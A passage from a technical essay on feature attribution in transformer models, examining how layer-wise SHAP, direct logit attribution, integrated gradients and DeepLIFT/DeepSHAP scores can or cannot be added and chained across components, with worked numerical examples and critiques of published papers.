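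The paper says that the masked texts go to BERT through a "lambda function", a short piece of code that determines which number SHAP receives. It also says that SHAP calculates how much removing a phrase "changes the model's output". Taken literally, this means that both sets of values explain the same function, so the embedding and the encoder should have identical scores. Any difference between them would be an artefact of the masking or the sampling.

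The other possibility is that the lambda function returned a number computed from each layer's own vectors. The two sets could then differ for good reasons, but they would measure different things, possibly in different units. The paper names a code repository but doesn't specify the function in its text, so it is unclear which of these Thogesan and colleagues did. The scores therefore either contain no information about layers or have a meaning that depends on the unspecified function.

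### Context and the embedding

The embedding scores have a separate difficulty, because a token's embedding depends only on the token, its position and its segment. Replacing "typical" with padding does not change the vectors for "a fresh, quirky charm", provided the phrase stays at the same positions.

Thogesan and colleagues use context to explain many of their embedding scores. They say that earlier criticism reduces the effect of "romantic", and that "but" changes the sentiment of what came before it. The embedding alone can't produce either effect. A simple test would be to put "a fresh, quirky charm" at the same positions in an unrelated sentence. If the score describes only the phrase's embedding vectors, it must be exactly the same in both sentences.

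*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* shows the limit with a small network trained to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to decide, from the vectors at a given layer, which digits it could mask without changing the network's answer. At the embedding layer, the classifier could not discard any digits, because a digit's vector contains nothing about the question. One layer later, after the network had combined each digit with the question, the classifier kept only the 8s and 1s.

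One defense of a contextual score at the embedding is that training has given "formula" a general association with criticism, which its vector may well contain. That association is reasonable to measure, but it's the same in every review, so it can't reflect what this reviewer wrote earlier in the sentence.

The other is to use layer integrated gradients, changing the embedding vectors and measuring the final score. The encoder then produces any effect that context has on the result. At the embedding, this is the same calculation as the ordinary integrated gradients that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, so it explains the whole model. "Embedding" in the label would refer only to where the researcher made the change.

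### Four readings of "a fresh, quirky charm"

The best reply to these objections is that each of the four quantities is legitimate to report, as long as the researcher says which one it is. Sarpong and Commey take a similar position on attribution in general. They argue that when two methods disagree, it is usually a mistake to ask which is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist of what to report. For a layer score, researchers would also need to report at least where they made a change and where they measured its effect.

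This reply is right, but the premise still needs revising, because most of these scores describe a stretch of the model rather than a single component. Input masking covers the whole model, the effect on a layer's output covers everything up to that layer, and layer integrated gradients covers everything after it. The embedding is an exception because it takes words directly as input, but its output contains no context.

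The phrase "a fresh, quirky charm" had a negative score at the embedding and a positive one at the encoder. What this change means depends on what the score measures.

| Quantity | Negative at the embedding | Positive at the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input masking | The phrase lowers the final score | Impossible if the first value is right, because both are the same number |
| Effect on the layer's output | The phrase's fixed vectors point in a direction that the researcher has labelled negative | The phrase moves the encoder's output in the positive direction |
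| Layer integrated gradients | The phrase lowers the final score | The vectors at the phrase's positions, which now include context, raise the final score |
| Logit lens, with phrases hidden | Impossible, because the marker's vector is the same for every review | The phrase raises the score that the head gives at that layer |

The second row requires a direction in the vector space that stands for positive sentiment, and the paper doesn't mention one. Layer integrated gradients comes closest to the paper's account, in which the encoder links the phrase to the earlier part of the sentence and identifies it as praise. This method allows a score's sign to change between layers, as it did for "good" in the invented example. But on this reading, the negative value at the embedding already includes everything the encoder does with the phrase, so "a fresh, quirky charm" counted against a positive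 prediction.

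## When scores from different components can be added

Scores from different components can be added only if they have the same unit and are separate parts of one total. Suppose layer integrated gradients gives "a fresh, quirky charm" a score of −0.3 at the embedding and +0.5 at the encoder. Both scores are in logits, but they can't be added to give the phrase a total contribution of +0.2, because each layer's scores already account for the whole decision.

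### Counting the same effect twice

Adding the invented scores for "not good" at two layers shows what goes wrong.

| Position | Embedding | Middle layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| "good" | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| The two markers | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.6 | −0.6 | **−1.2** |

The sum explains a change of −1.2 in a score that changed by only −0.6. It also gives "good" a negative value, although the word's effect on the decision is +0.2. In general, if the scores $a_i^{(l)}$ are complete at each of $L$ layers, then

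$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i a_i^{(l)}=L\,\bigl[F(x)-F(x')\bigr]$$

For the twelve layers of BERT, the total would be −7.2.

Dividing by the number of layers brings the total back to −0.6, but the result then depends on which layers the researcher includes. Averaging the two columns gives "not" a score of −0.45. Adding the last layer, where both words score zero, shrinks that to −0.3. The word seems to matter less only because the average now includes a layer where its information has moved to the classification marker.

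The 2025 summing formula has the same problem if both of its sets of SHAP values measure the final score, which is one way to read the paper. Every phrase would then get exactly twice its whole-model value. The ranking of the phrases would still be right, but it would be the same without the layers.

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual layer scores are correct, because it is easy to construct scores that add up. For example, a researcher could apply the logit lens after every layer and credit each layer with the change in its reading since the previous layer. These changes must sum to the difference between the first and last readings, because the intermediate readings cancel. They would do so even if the intermediate readings were nonsense, as the lens's readings of early layers often are.

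### Adding lengths to logits

Scores in different units cause a separate problem, for example when a researcher scores words A and B by vector length at the embedding and by their effect in logits at the encoder.

| Word | Embedding (vector length) | Encoder (logits) | Raw sum | Sum after scaling each component to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.08 |

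A ranks first when we add the raw scores. If we divide each component's scores by their total before adding, A gets 0.75 and 0.17, B gets 0.25 and 0.83, and B ranks first.

Neither ranking is well justified. The raw sum arbitrarily treats one unit of length as worth one logit. The words would tie if one unit were worth 0.1 logits. Scaling assumes that the embedding and the encoder matter equally, but their relative importance is one of the things a component-wise analysis is supposed to measure. The scaled values would not change if the encoder's scores were 0.001 and 0.005.

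Scaling scores by their total also reverses their signs when the total is negative. Dividing −0.8 and +0.2 by their total of −0.6 gives +1.33 and −0.33, so "not", which scored −0.8, now seems to favour a positive label. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values keeps the signs, but the scores are still not in logits.

A better way to convert a vector into logits is to take its dot product with the weights of the output head, as the model does with its own final vector.

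### Splitting a logit into what each component wrote

In a typical decoder-only model, the final vector in the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added to it. The model divides this vector by a single number, the normalisation scale, and the output head then computes the logits. If we hold the scale fixed, both steps are linear, so the logit of token $t$ is a sum with one term per component:

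$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigl(x_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l+m_l)\Bigr)\cdot(g\odot u_t)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the scale, $g$ holds the normalisation's learned weights, and $u_t$ holds the output head's weights for $t$. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of this formula for a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Reading off the terms is called direct logit attribution.

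For example, suppose the dot products are +0.4 for the embedding, +2.0 for attention and −3.6 for the feed-forward blocks, and the scale is 2. Dividing by the scale gives terms of +0.2, +1.0 and −1.8, which sum to −0.6. These terms can be added because they are separate parts of the same total and have the same unit.

The terms do not predict what would happen without a component, even if the outputs of all the other components stayed the same. Removing attention's output also changes the scale. If the scale falls from 2 to 1.5, the remaining score is −3.2/1.5, or about −2.1, instead of the −1.6 you would get from the remaining terms. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that this can badly distort removal experiments. Taking components out of GPT-2 shrinks the residual stream, which inflates all the logits, and the measured effect on the predicted token's logit could even have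 the opposite sign from the predicted effect. Oskin recommends measuring the token's lead over its strongest competitor instead.

BERT is more complicated because it normalises after every block, so whatever an early block writes gets rescaled many times. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out the sum for this design. They write the final vector at a position as

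$$e=i+h+f+c$$

where $i$ comes from the input embedding, $h$ from all the attention blocks, $f$ from all the feed-forward blocks, and $c$ from the biases, which are constants that the model learned in training, and from the mean that each normalisation subtracts. Each part includes the effect of every later normalisation. For the embedding $x_0$, this means all 24 that follow the blocks:

$$i=\frac{\bigodot_{\lambda=1}^{24} g_\lambda}{\prod_{\lambda=1}^{24}s_\lambda}\odot x_0$$

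The $g_\lambda$ are the learned weights of the normalisations and the $s_\lambda$ are their scales. The four parts matched BERT's actual vectors to within one ten-millionth.

Mickus and colleagues then measured each part's share of the final vector as its dot product with that vector, divided by the vector's squared length. The shares sum to 1. They averaged these shares over 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, almost 900,000 tokens. In pre-trained BERT, the input's share started out dominant but fell to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention share never averaged above 0.3 at any layer, while the feed-forward share was 0.4 or more at most layers. The biases made up as much as 23 per cent of the output, though their share was much smaller in two versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks. Biases don't come from any word, so a merged account of the words' contributions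 has to include a part that isn't assigned to any word.

The sum has two important limits. Its parts aren't independent, because the scales depend on the size of the vectors from earlier layers. The feed-forward part also isn't a linear mixture of its inputs. When Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each feed-forward block's inputs to its outputs, the map left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance unexplained.

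A sentiment classifier's output head uses only the vector at the classification marker, and the input part of that vector comes from the marker's own embedding. The words of the review can affect this part only through the scales. In the sum, a phrase like "a fresh, quirky charm" would therefore have a direct embedding score close to zero, and nearly all of its effect would appear under attention and the feed-forward blocks.

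The embedding still matters, because every later block depends on it. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in general had almost no direct effect on the logits, although removing them had a large effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* criticises direct logit attribution for missing these indirect effects, and traces the target logit backwards through the layers to include them.

### Scoring words within each term

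Each term also mixes many words, so the decomposition alone gives scores to components but not to words.

Shapley's condition about adding games together offers a way to get both. Let $v_c(S)$ be component $c$'s term in the score when only the words in $S$ are visible. The terms sum to the full score for every masked review, as long as each run uses its own normalisation scale. The word's Shapley values for the separate terms must then sum to its Shapley value for the whole model:

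$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_c\phi_i(v_c)$$

Suppose the attention and feed-forward terms for "not good" are as follows, with the rest of the score equal to zero.

| Visible words | Attention | Feed-forward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| "good" | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| "not good" | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Applying the Shapley formula to each column gives one score for each word in each component.

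| Word | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.8 |
| "good" | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.2 |

The totals are the familiar −0.8 and +0.2. This takes no more runs than whole-model Shapley values, because every run produces all the terms.

So scores from different components can be added if the researcher defines them in this way, but they measure less than they may seem to. The −0.65 is only the part of the effect of "not" that the feed-forward blocks wrote to the final vector. An earlier attention block may have brought "not" and "good" together, but its score would not include that contribution.

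### Cancellation

Suppose two words have these scores, all of them in logits and all parts of the same total.

| Word | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum of magnitudes | Net sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "charm" | +3.0 | −2.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| "fresh" | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

A chart that stacks the magnitudes makes "charm" look about nine times as important as "fresh". The net sums, which match the effect on the decision, put "fresh" slightly ahead. But they don't show that "charm" has a large effect on two components, which matters to anyone who plans to change one of those components.

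Oskin measured how much this choice matters in real models. He trained a twelve-layer model with GPT-2's design and split its logits among 46,080 components, each a single unit of a feed-forward block or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, 53 components were enough to reach 90 per cent of the net sum, but it took 23,971 to reach 90 per cent of the summed magnitudes. The contributions against the predicted token were about 20 times the net sum in this model, and the median over 18 models was 7 times.

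He also tested the rankings by removing the top 64 components. The predicted token's logit fell by 5.5 times the average change in the other logits when he ranked components by net contribution, but only by 3.2 times when he ranked them by magnitude. Ranking by magnitude does worse because it includes components that oppose the prediction, and removing these can raise the logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports a similar result. It tested on Llama 3.1 whether the top-ranked components were necessary and sufficient for the prediction, and its scores did better than ranking by vector length alone, with totals of 123.5 against 67.2 on factual sentences.

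A large negative contribution is not always evidence against the prediction. Oskin looked for components that suppress a particular rival token, so that removing them would let it win. He found none, since the contributions against a losing candidate were no different from those against any other token. He thinks the opposing contributions mostly come from keeping the model's residual stream organised. If he is right, readers who see a component's −2.5 in red on a chart may wrongly conclude that the component opposes "charm".

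Kobayashi et al. (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that steps within a single layer can partly cancel each other's effects. For every pair of positions, they measured how much one contributes to the vector at the other, before and after each step of the layer. They tested eleven BERT-type models and two decoder-only models on Wikipedia texts and film-review sentences from SST-2. The feed-forward block changed the pattern of contributions considerably, but the residual connection and normalisation that follow it undid much of the change.

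The residual connection weakens the feed-forward block's effect by adding back the vector that went into the block, which in most layers was more than twice as long as the block's output. Normalisation weakens it by shrinking the few dimensions in which the feed-forward output is unusually large, because its learned weights tend to be small there. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 per cent of dimensions with the smallest weights, the average change due to the feed-forward block fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and almost disappeared in GPT-2, from 0.15 to 0.02. A value of 0 would mean that the block left the ranking of position pairs unchanged. These numbers come from vector lengths, so they don't measure how many logits cancel, but they do show that a feed-forward score can be misleading if the researcher measures it before the rest of the layer has acted.

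### Components that erase earlier output

Cancellation can also happen because a later component reads what an earlier one wrote and removes it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a small four-layer decoder-only model. One attention head in the first layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the vector stays almost unchanged through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write in the opposite direction and together remove a median of 90.7 per cent of it.

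To check that this was a response to the first head, the researchers removed its output from the values those six heads read. About 91 per cent of the vector then remained after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12 per cent in a normal run.

Direct logit attribution scores the first head's output without accounting for its later erasure. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent contribution. In one test, the model completed a sentence about a cupboard with "bottom" rather than "top", and the first head seemed to favour "bottom". Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with unrelated text. Its score for "bottom" hardly changed, so the score could not have come from anything in the sentence. The scores of four other heads changed greatly in the same test.

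This was one head in one small model, but newer work suggests that something similar is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If both layers write vectors of equal length, the second removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

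The effect is absent at the start of training and appears gradually. It also depends directly on the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer almost completely reverses some directions and reinforces others. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect, so not all transformers have it.

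The sum is still correct when some heads erase part of another head's contribution. If one head contributes +1.0 and others remove 0.61 of it, the total includes both numbers, for a net of +0.39. But the purpose of component scores is to let people read the parts separately, and someone who sees only the +1.0 will think the first head matters more than it does.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured how removing a component changes the contributions of later layers. They ran their Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention block with that block's output on a different prompt.

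After a block was removed, a later attention block often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a block with a direct contribution of +1.0 would then reduce the logit by only about 0.3. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, cannot be the cause, because this model was trained without it.

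Oskin found the same kind of gap in his twelve-layer model. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of those contributions.

There are two reasonable measures of a component's importance, its direct effect and its total effect, but only direct effects add up to the logit. The direct effect is the component's own term in the logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher removes the component and lets the rest of the model respond. Suppose one head contributes +1.0 and a backup head would contribute the same +1.0 if the first were missing. Their direct effects are +1.0 and 0, which sum to the correct total of +1.0. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so their total effects sum to 0. If instead two components produce +1.0 only when both are present, removing either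 one loses the full +1.0, so their total effects sum to +2.0.

Shapley values can fix this too, with components as the players instead of words. In both examples, each component would get 0.5. BERT has 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, so the exact calculation would need $2^{24}$ runs, or nearly 17 million, for each sentence. Sampling would reduce the number of runs, as it does for words.

### Two methods that fuse unlike scores

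Two methods published in 2026 combine scores that are not terms of one logit. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call theirs Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients. At each layer it computes integrated gradients for every position, and also the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights. It combines the two in a matrix for each block $b$:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Bigl[\lambda\,\nabla A^{(b)}\odot\text{Norm}(R^{(l)})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{Norm}(R^{(l)})\Bigr]+I$$

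$R^{(l)}$ holds the integrated gradients scores at the corresponding layer, and Norm rescales them. $\nabla A^{(b)}$ holds the attention gradients, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The method then multiplies the matrices of all the blocks together, as the older attention rollout method does with attention weights. Multiplying the layers instead of adding them avoids the double count.

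The method does not keep the scores in logits, however. Integrated gradients is complete at each layer, but rescaling the scores and multiplying them by another quantity breaks this property, and Mersha and Kalita claim only approximate conservation. The signs can also change meaning, because the product of two negative values is positive. For example, if a position has a relevance of −0.5 and an attention gradient of −0.4, their product is +0.2.

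The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets. Mersha and Kalita chose it by hand, which they list as a limitation. They used $\lambda=1$ in all their experiments, which removes the second term and leaves only the product.

For text, they measured how well the highest-scoring words in film reviews matched the words people had marked as reasons for the label. Their method beat the older ones they tried. But this measures agreement with people, whose reasons may differ from the model's. A version that used only the last layer also beat the older methods, so the gain can't all come from merging layers. They also ran tests that delete or insert the most important parts of the input, but only on images. There the merged method scored 0.617 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.215 for deletion, where lower is better. The closest competitor, an earlier method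 that also uses attention gradients, scored 0.567 and 0.237.

Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026), in *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, which appeared in the journal PLOS ONE, use a weighted average:

$$\text{Score}_i=\alpha\,\hat S_i+(1-\alpha)\,\hat C_i$$

Here $\hat S_i$ is a normalised integrated gradients score from the last four layers, $\hat C_i$ is the normalised change in the model's confidence when the word is masked or replaced, and $\alpha$ is set to 0.6.

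The two scores estimate the same thing in different ways, so averaging them does not count anything twice. But they can have opposite signs. In "not good", integrated gradients gives "good" +0.2, while hiding "good" raises the model's score from −0.6 to −0.2, which makes its intervention score −0.4. Without normalisation, a weight of $\alpha=0.6$ on integrated gradients gives an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04, and $\alpha=0.7$ gives +0.02. Dividing each method's scores by its largest magnitude before averaging gives +0.04 with $\alpha=0.6$. Whether "good" counts for or against a positive label therefore depends on our choice of weight and normalisation, which has nothing to do with the model.

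Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy describe $\alpha=0.6$ as a "design choice", not the result of optimisation. Their table of how fidelity varies with $\alpha$ illustrates what they expect rather than what they measured. It lists fidelity of 0.86 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.91 at $\alpha=0.75$, but they measured 0.76 at $\alpha=0.6$.

That 0.76 was the best of the four methods they compared, but the results behind it are hard to interpret. When they removed the words the hybrid method ranked highest, the model's confidence fell by 5.9 per cent, the smallest fall of the four, while attention weights produced the largest, at 12.5 per cent. A larger fall normally counts as a better result, because removing important words should hurt the prediction. The hybrid had the best result when they put words back, at 82.3 per cent, but the paper doesn't explain how it combines the two results into one score. It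 also reports running times for integrated gradients on GPT-3.5 without explaining how the researchers got the gradients, which OpenAI's public interface does not provide. In a separate study, 15 people rated the hybrid explanations 4.5 out of 5 for trustworthiness, against 3.7 for the intervention scores alone.

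## When scores can be chained from one component to the next

Splitting the logit into a sum leaves out how later blocks use an early block's output, which chaining is meant to include. If one set of scores gives the effect of each embedding vector on the decision, and another gives the effect of each word on each vector, multiplying the two should give the effect of each word on the decision.

### Linear components

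This works perfectly if every component is linear, which means that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. The words feed two hidden units (single numbers inside the model), and the units feed the output:

$$h_1=x_1+2x_2,\qquad h_2=3x_1-x_2,\qquad y=2h_1-h_2$$

The first word reaches the output by two paths. The weights on the path through $h_1$ are 1 and 2, and their product is 2. The weights on the path through $h_2$ are 3 and −1, and their product is −3. The word's total score is the sum of these products, −1.

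| Word | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives $y=-x_1+5x_2$, so the word totals are right. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same numbers. The column totals are also right, since they are the two terms of $y$. The four numbers in the middle show which word had its effect through which component, which separate totals for words and components did not show.

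Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give the rule for any stack of linear layers. With $x_i'$ for the baseline, a word's score is

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{\text{steps}}w$$

where the product runs over the weights $w$ along one path from the word to the output. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices does the same calculation for all words at once.

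Chaining also avoids counting the output twice, as adding the scores of consecutive layers would. The second layer's scores of 6 and −2 already add up to the whole output of 4, and chaining only divides them among the words.

BERT isn't linear, though. Its feed-forward blocks use a curved activation function, its attention weights depend on the text, and its normalisation divides by a number that varies with the input. Each component's slope therefore changes from input to input, so there is no single weight to multiply.

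### The rescale rule

One solution is to use the average slope between the baseline and the input. This is the idea of DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, developed for neural networks in general. The researcher runs the network on the baseline and on the real input, and records how much each unit changes. Write $\Delta x$ for the change in a unit $x$ and $C(x,t)$ for its contribution to the change in a later unit $t$. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

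$$m(x,t)=\frac{C(x,t)}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers then chain in the same way as weights, with a sum over the units $u$ in a layer between $x$ and $t$:

$$m(x,t)=\sum_{u}m(x,u)\,m(u,t)$$

For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function with a single input, such as the activation function in a feed-forward block, DeepLIFT's rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the change in output divided by the change in input.

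An average slope helps when a network has more evidence than it needs. Suppose either of two words of praise is enough for a score of 1:

$$h=\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=1-h$$

With both words present, deleting just one doesn't change the score and the gradient is zero, so both methods give each word no credit. The rescale rule divides the change in $h$, which falls from 1 to 0, by the change in the sum inside the maximum, which falls from 1 to −1. The multiplier is therefore ½, and each word gets ½.

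DeepLIFT gives biases no score, because they are the same in both runs and cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. A chain built on differences therefore doesn't have the unassigned remainder that biases left in Mickus and colleagues' additive split. A bias can still affect the scores, though, by moving the point at which a unit switches on.

The method also needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas integrated gradients needs one for every step of its path. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through concepts, presents DeepLIFT's chain rule as a single-point alternative to that repeated calculation. However, the linear and rescale rules don't cover every operation in a transformer. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so this multiplication needs its own rule.

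### Chaining separate models

The best practical case for chaining comes from finance. A bank may decide on a loan with a model that uses a credit score and a fraud score, each from another company's model. By explaining its own model, the bank learns only that the two scores matter. It can't use ordinary SHAP to explain the whole series of models, because the other companies keep theirs private.

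Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the rescale rule to this situation and call the method DeepSHAP, a name that Lundberg and Lee had already used for an earlier version. Let $\Phi_i$ be a table of local scores for the $i$-th model in the series, with a row for each of its inputs and a column for each of its outputs. Let $\Delta_i$ be the changes in those outputs between the baseline and the input. Starting from the last model, $k$, the scores pass backwards:

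$$\psi^k=\Phi_k,\qquad \psi^i=\Phi_i\,\bigl(\psi^{i+1}\oslash\Delta_i\bigr)$$

The symbol $\oslash$ means entry-by-entry division, with the result set to 0 where the change is 0. If the credit score rose by 50 points and its attribution for the bank's decision is +0.2, each point is worth 0.004. An item in the customer's record that raised the credit score by 30 points therefore gets +0.12.

Chen and colleagues prove that the scores at every stage sum to the difference between the final predictions for the input and the baseline. The local scores in each column of $\Phi_i$ add up to the change in the corresponding output. Dividing them by that change and multiplying by the output's score from the next model therefore gives scores that add up to the output's score. By induction, the total is the same at every stage. They also prove that the result equals the Shapley values if every model in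 the series is linear.

In their simulated example, a fraud model and a credit model fed their scores into a bank's model that predicted whether homeowners would repay a line of credit. The chain traced the two scores back to facts such as the months since the applicant's last delinquency. The researchers then replaced the five highest-scoring of the 22 features with average values. On this test, DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods with access to all the models, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster.

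The companies need to use consistent baselines. If the bank measures a credit score against the average customer and the credit company measures its inputs against a blank record, the credit company has explained a different change in the credit score from the one in the bank's calculation. Similarly, merging scores from the embedding and the encoder requires the encoder's baseline vectors to be the ones that the embedding produces for the baseline text.

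Chen and colleagues showed that, with several baselines, Shapley values require computing a separate attribution for each baseline and then averaging the results. The original DeepSHAP instead averaged the inputs into a single baseline and ran the chain once. A single baseline can also hide features that match it. When Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier with an all-black baseline, dark parts of the picture got little credit even where the object was black. Averaging over 1,000 random images as baselines largely fixed this.

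### Exact steps that don't make an exact chain

A chain can have the right total and still divide it differently from the Shapley values. Take two words, a hidden sum and a threshold:

$$h=x_1+2x_2,\qquad y=\max(0,\,h-2)$$

With both words present, $h=3$ and $y=1$. With only the first word, $h=1$ and $y=0$, and with only the second, $h=2$ and $y=0$. Whichever word is added second raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each word a Shapley value of ½.

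The chained scores start from the two words' contributions to $h$, which are 1 and 2. Together the words raise $h$ by 3 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is ⅓ and the words get scores of ⅓ and ⅔. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here. As both words fade in together, $h$ exceeds 2 only in the last third of the path, so the average slope is also ⅓.

| Method | First word | Second word | Sum |
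|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Chained by the rescale rule | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |

Completeness holds in every row, so it can't show which division is right.

Each step of the chain is exact. The numbers 1 and 2 are the correct Shapley values for $h$, and $h$ correctly gets all the credit for $y$ because it is the threshold's only input. But the Shapley values of the whole are not the product of the Shapley values of the parts, because the threshold responds to particular combinations of words and the chain keeps only the size of each word's contribution to $h$. Chen and colleagues (2019) describe the rescale rule as computing an exact score for $h$ and then passing it back linearly, which they call "clearly an approximation".

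The ⅓ and ⅔ fit a different change to the input, so they aren't simply wrong. If the change is deleting a word, the two words are equally important, because removing either one takes the score from 1 to 0. If the change is halving a word's strength, the second word matters more, because halving it takes the score to 0, while halving the first takes it only to ½. A review can't contain half a word, but the vectors inside the model can shrink by half, so both changes make sense for a component. It would be a mistake, though, to present chained SHAP values as the model's SHAP values.

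*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 24 algorithms, classifies DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased for this reason. Methods that sample masked inputs have random error, which shrinks with more samples. Chaining scores gives the same answer every time, but more computation won't bring that answer closer to the Shapley values.

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias in several ways. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down, calculates exact scores for the two groups, and then divides each group's score among its members. It helps with functions such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$, whose output is the smaller of the two inputs. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the rescale rule gives all the credit to the first input, while RevealCancel gives each input ½, the same as Shapley.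 But in the threshold example both words push $h$ up, so they fall into one group and still get ⅓ and ⅔. Smaller groups would solve this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP, passes probability distributions through the layers instead of single values. According to the survey, it is less biased than DeepLIFT, but needs up to $d^2$ runs for $d$ features. It is still biased because it treats the inputs of each hidden unit as independent when they all come from the same words. ShapNets change the network so that each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, and calculating its Shapley values takes little compute. The scores are exact with one hidden layer but biased with several, because they have to be passed through the layers one after another. ShapNets therefore isolate the effect of chaining fairly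 well, since the bias returns even when the scores for every unit are exact.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to chains of this kind for another reason. They require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Their counterexample is this pair:

$$f=\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\bigr)$$

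$$g=\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr)$$

$f$ and $g$ always give the same output, because their inner sums differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. Both functions give 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

In $f$, the inner sum rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the last multiplier is ½. The first input contributes +3 to the sum and the second −1, so their scores are +1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the last multiplier is 1. The first input contributes +2 to the sum and the second −1, which are also their scores.

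| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The difference comes from where the network subtracts 1. In $g$, it subtracts 1 from the first input alone, before combining the two inputs. In $f$, it subtracts 1 from their sum, and the rescale rule spreads the reduction across both inputs by halving each one's contribution.

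Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule doesn't hold for "discrete gradients", which are ratios of finite changes. They print it as an inequality, which in shorter notation is

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}\neq\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}$$

Here $g$ is a system's input, $f$ its output and $h$ a step in between. If all three are single numbers, the two sides are equal, because $\Delta h$ cancels. Chaining can fail only when several inputs are combined. For example, if we set $x_2$ to 0 in the two networks above, the first input gets a score of 2 in both, because it is the only input left to account for an output of 2. With two inputs, there are many ways to divide the total, and the division depends on the wiring. In a transformer, attention combines every word with every other word, so the exception for single inputs is of little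 use.

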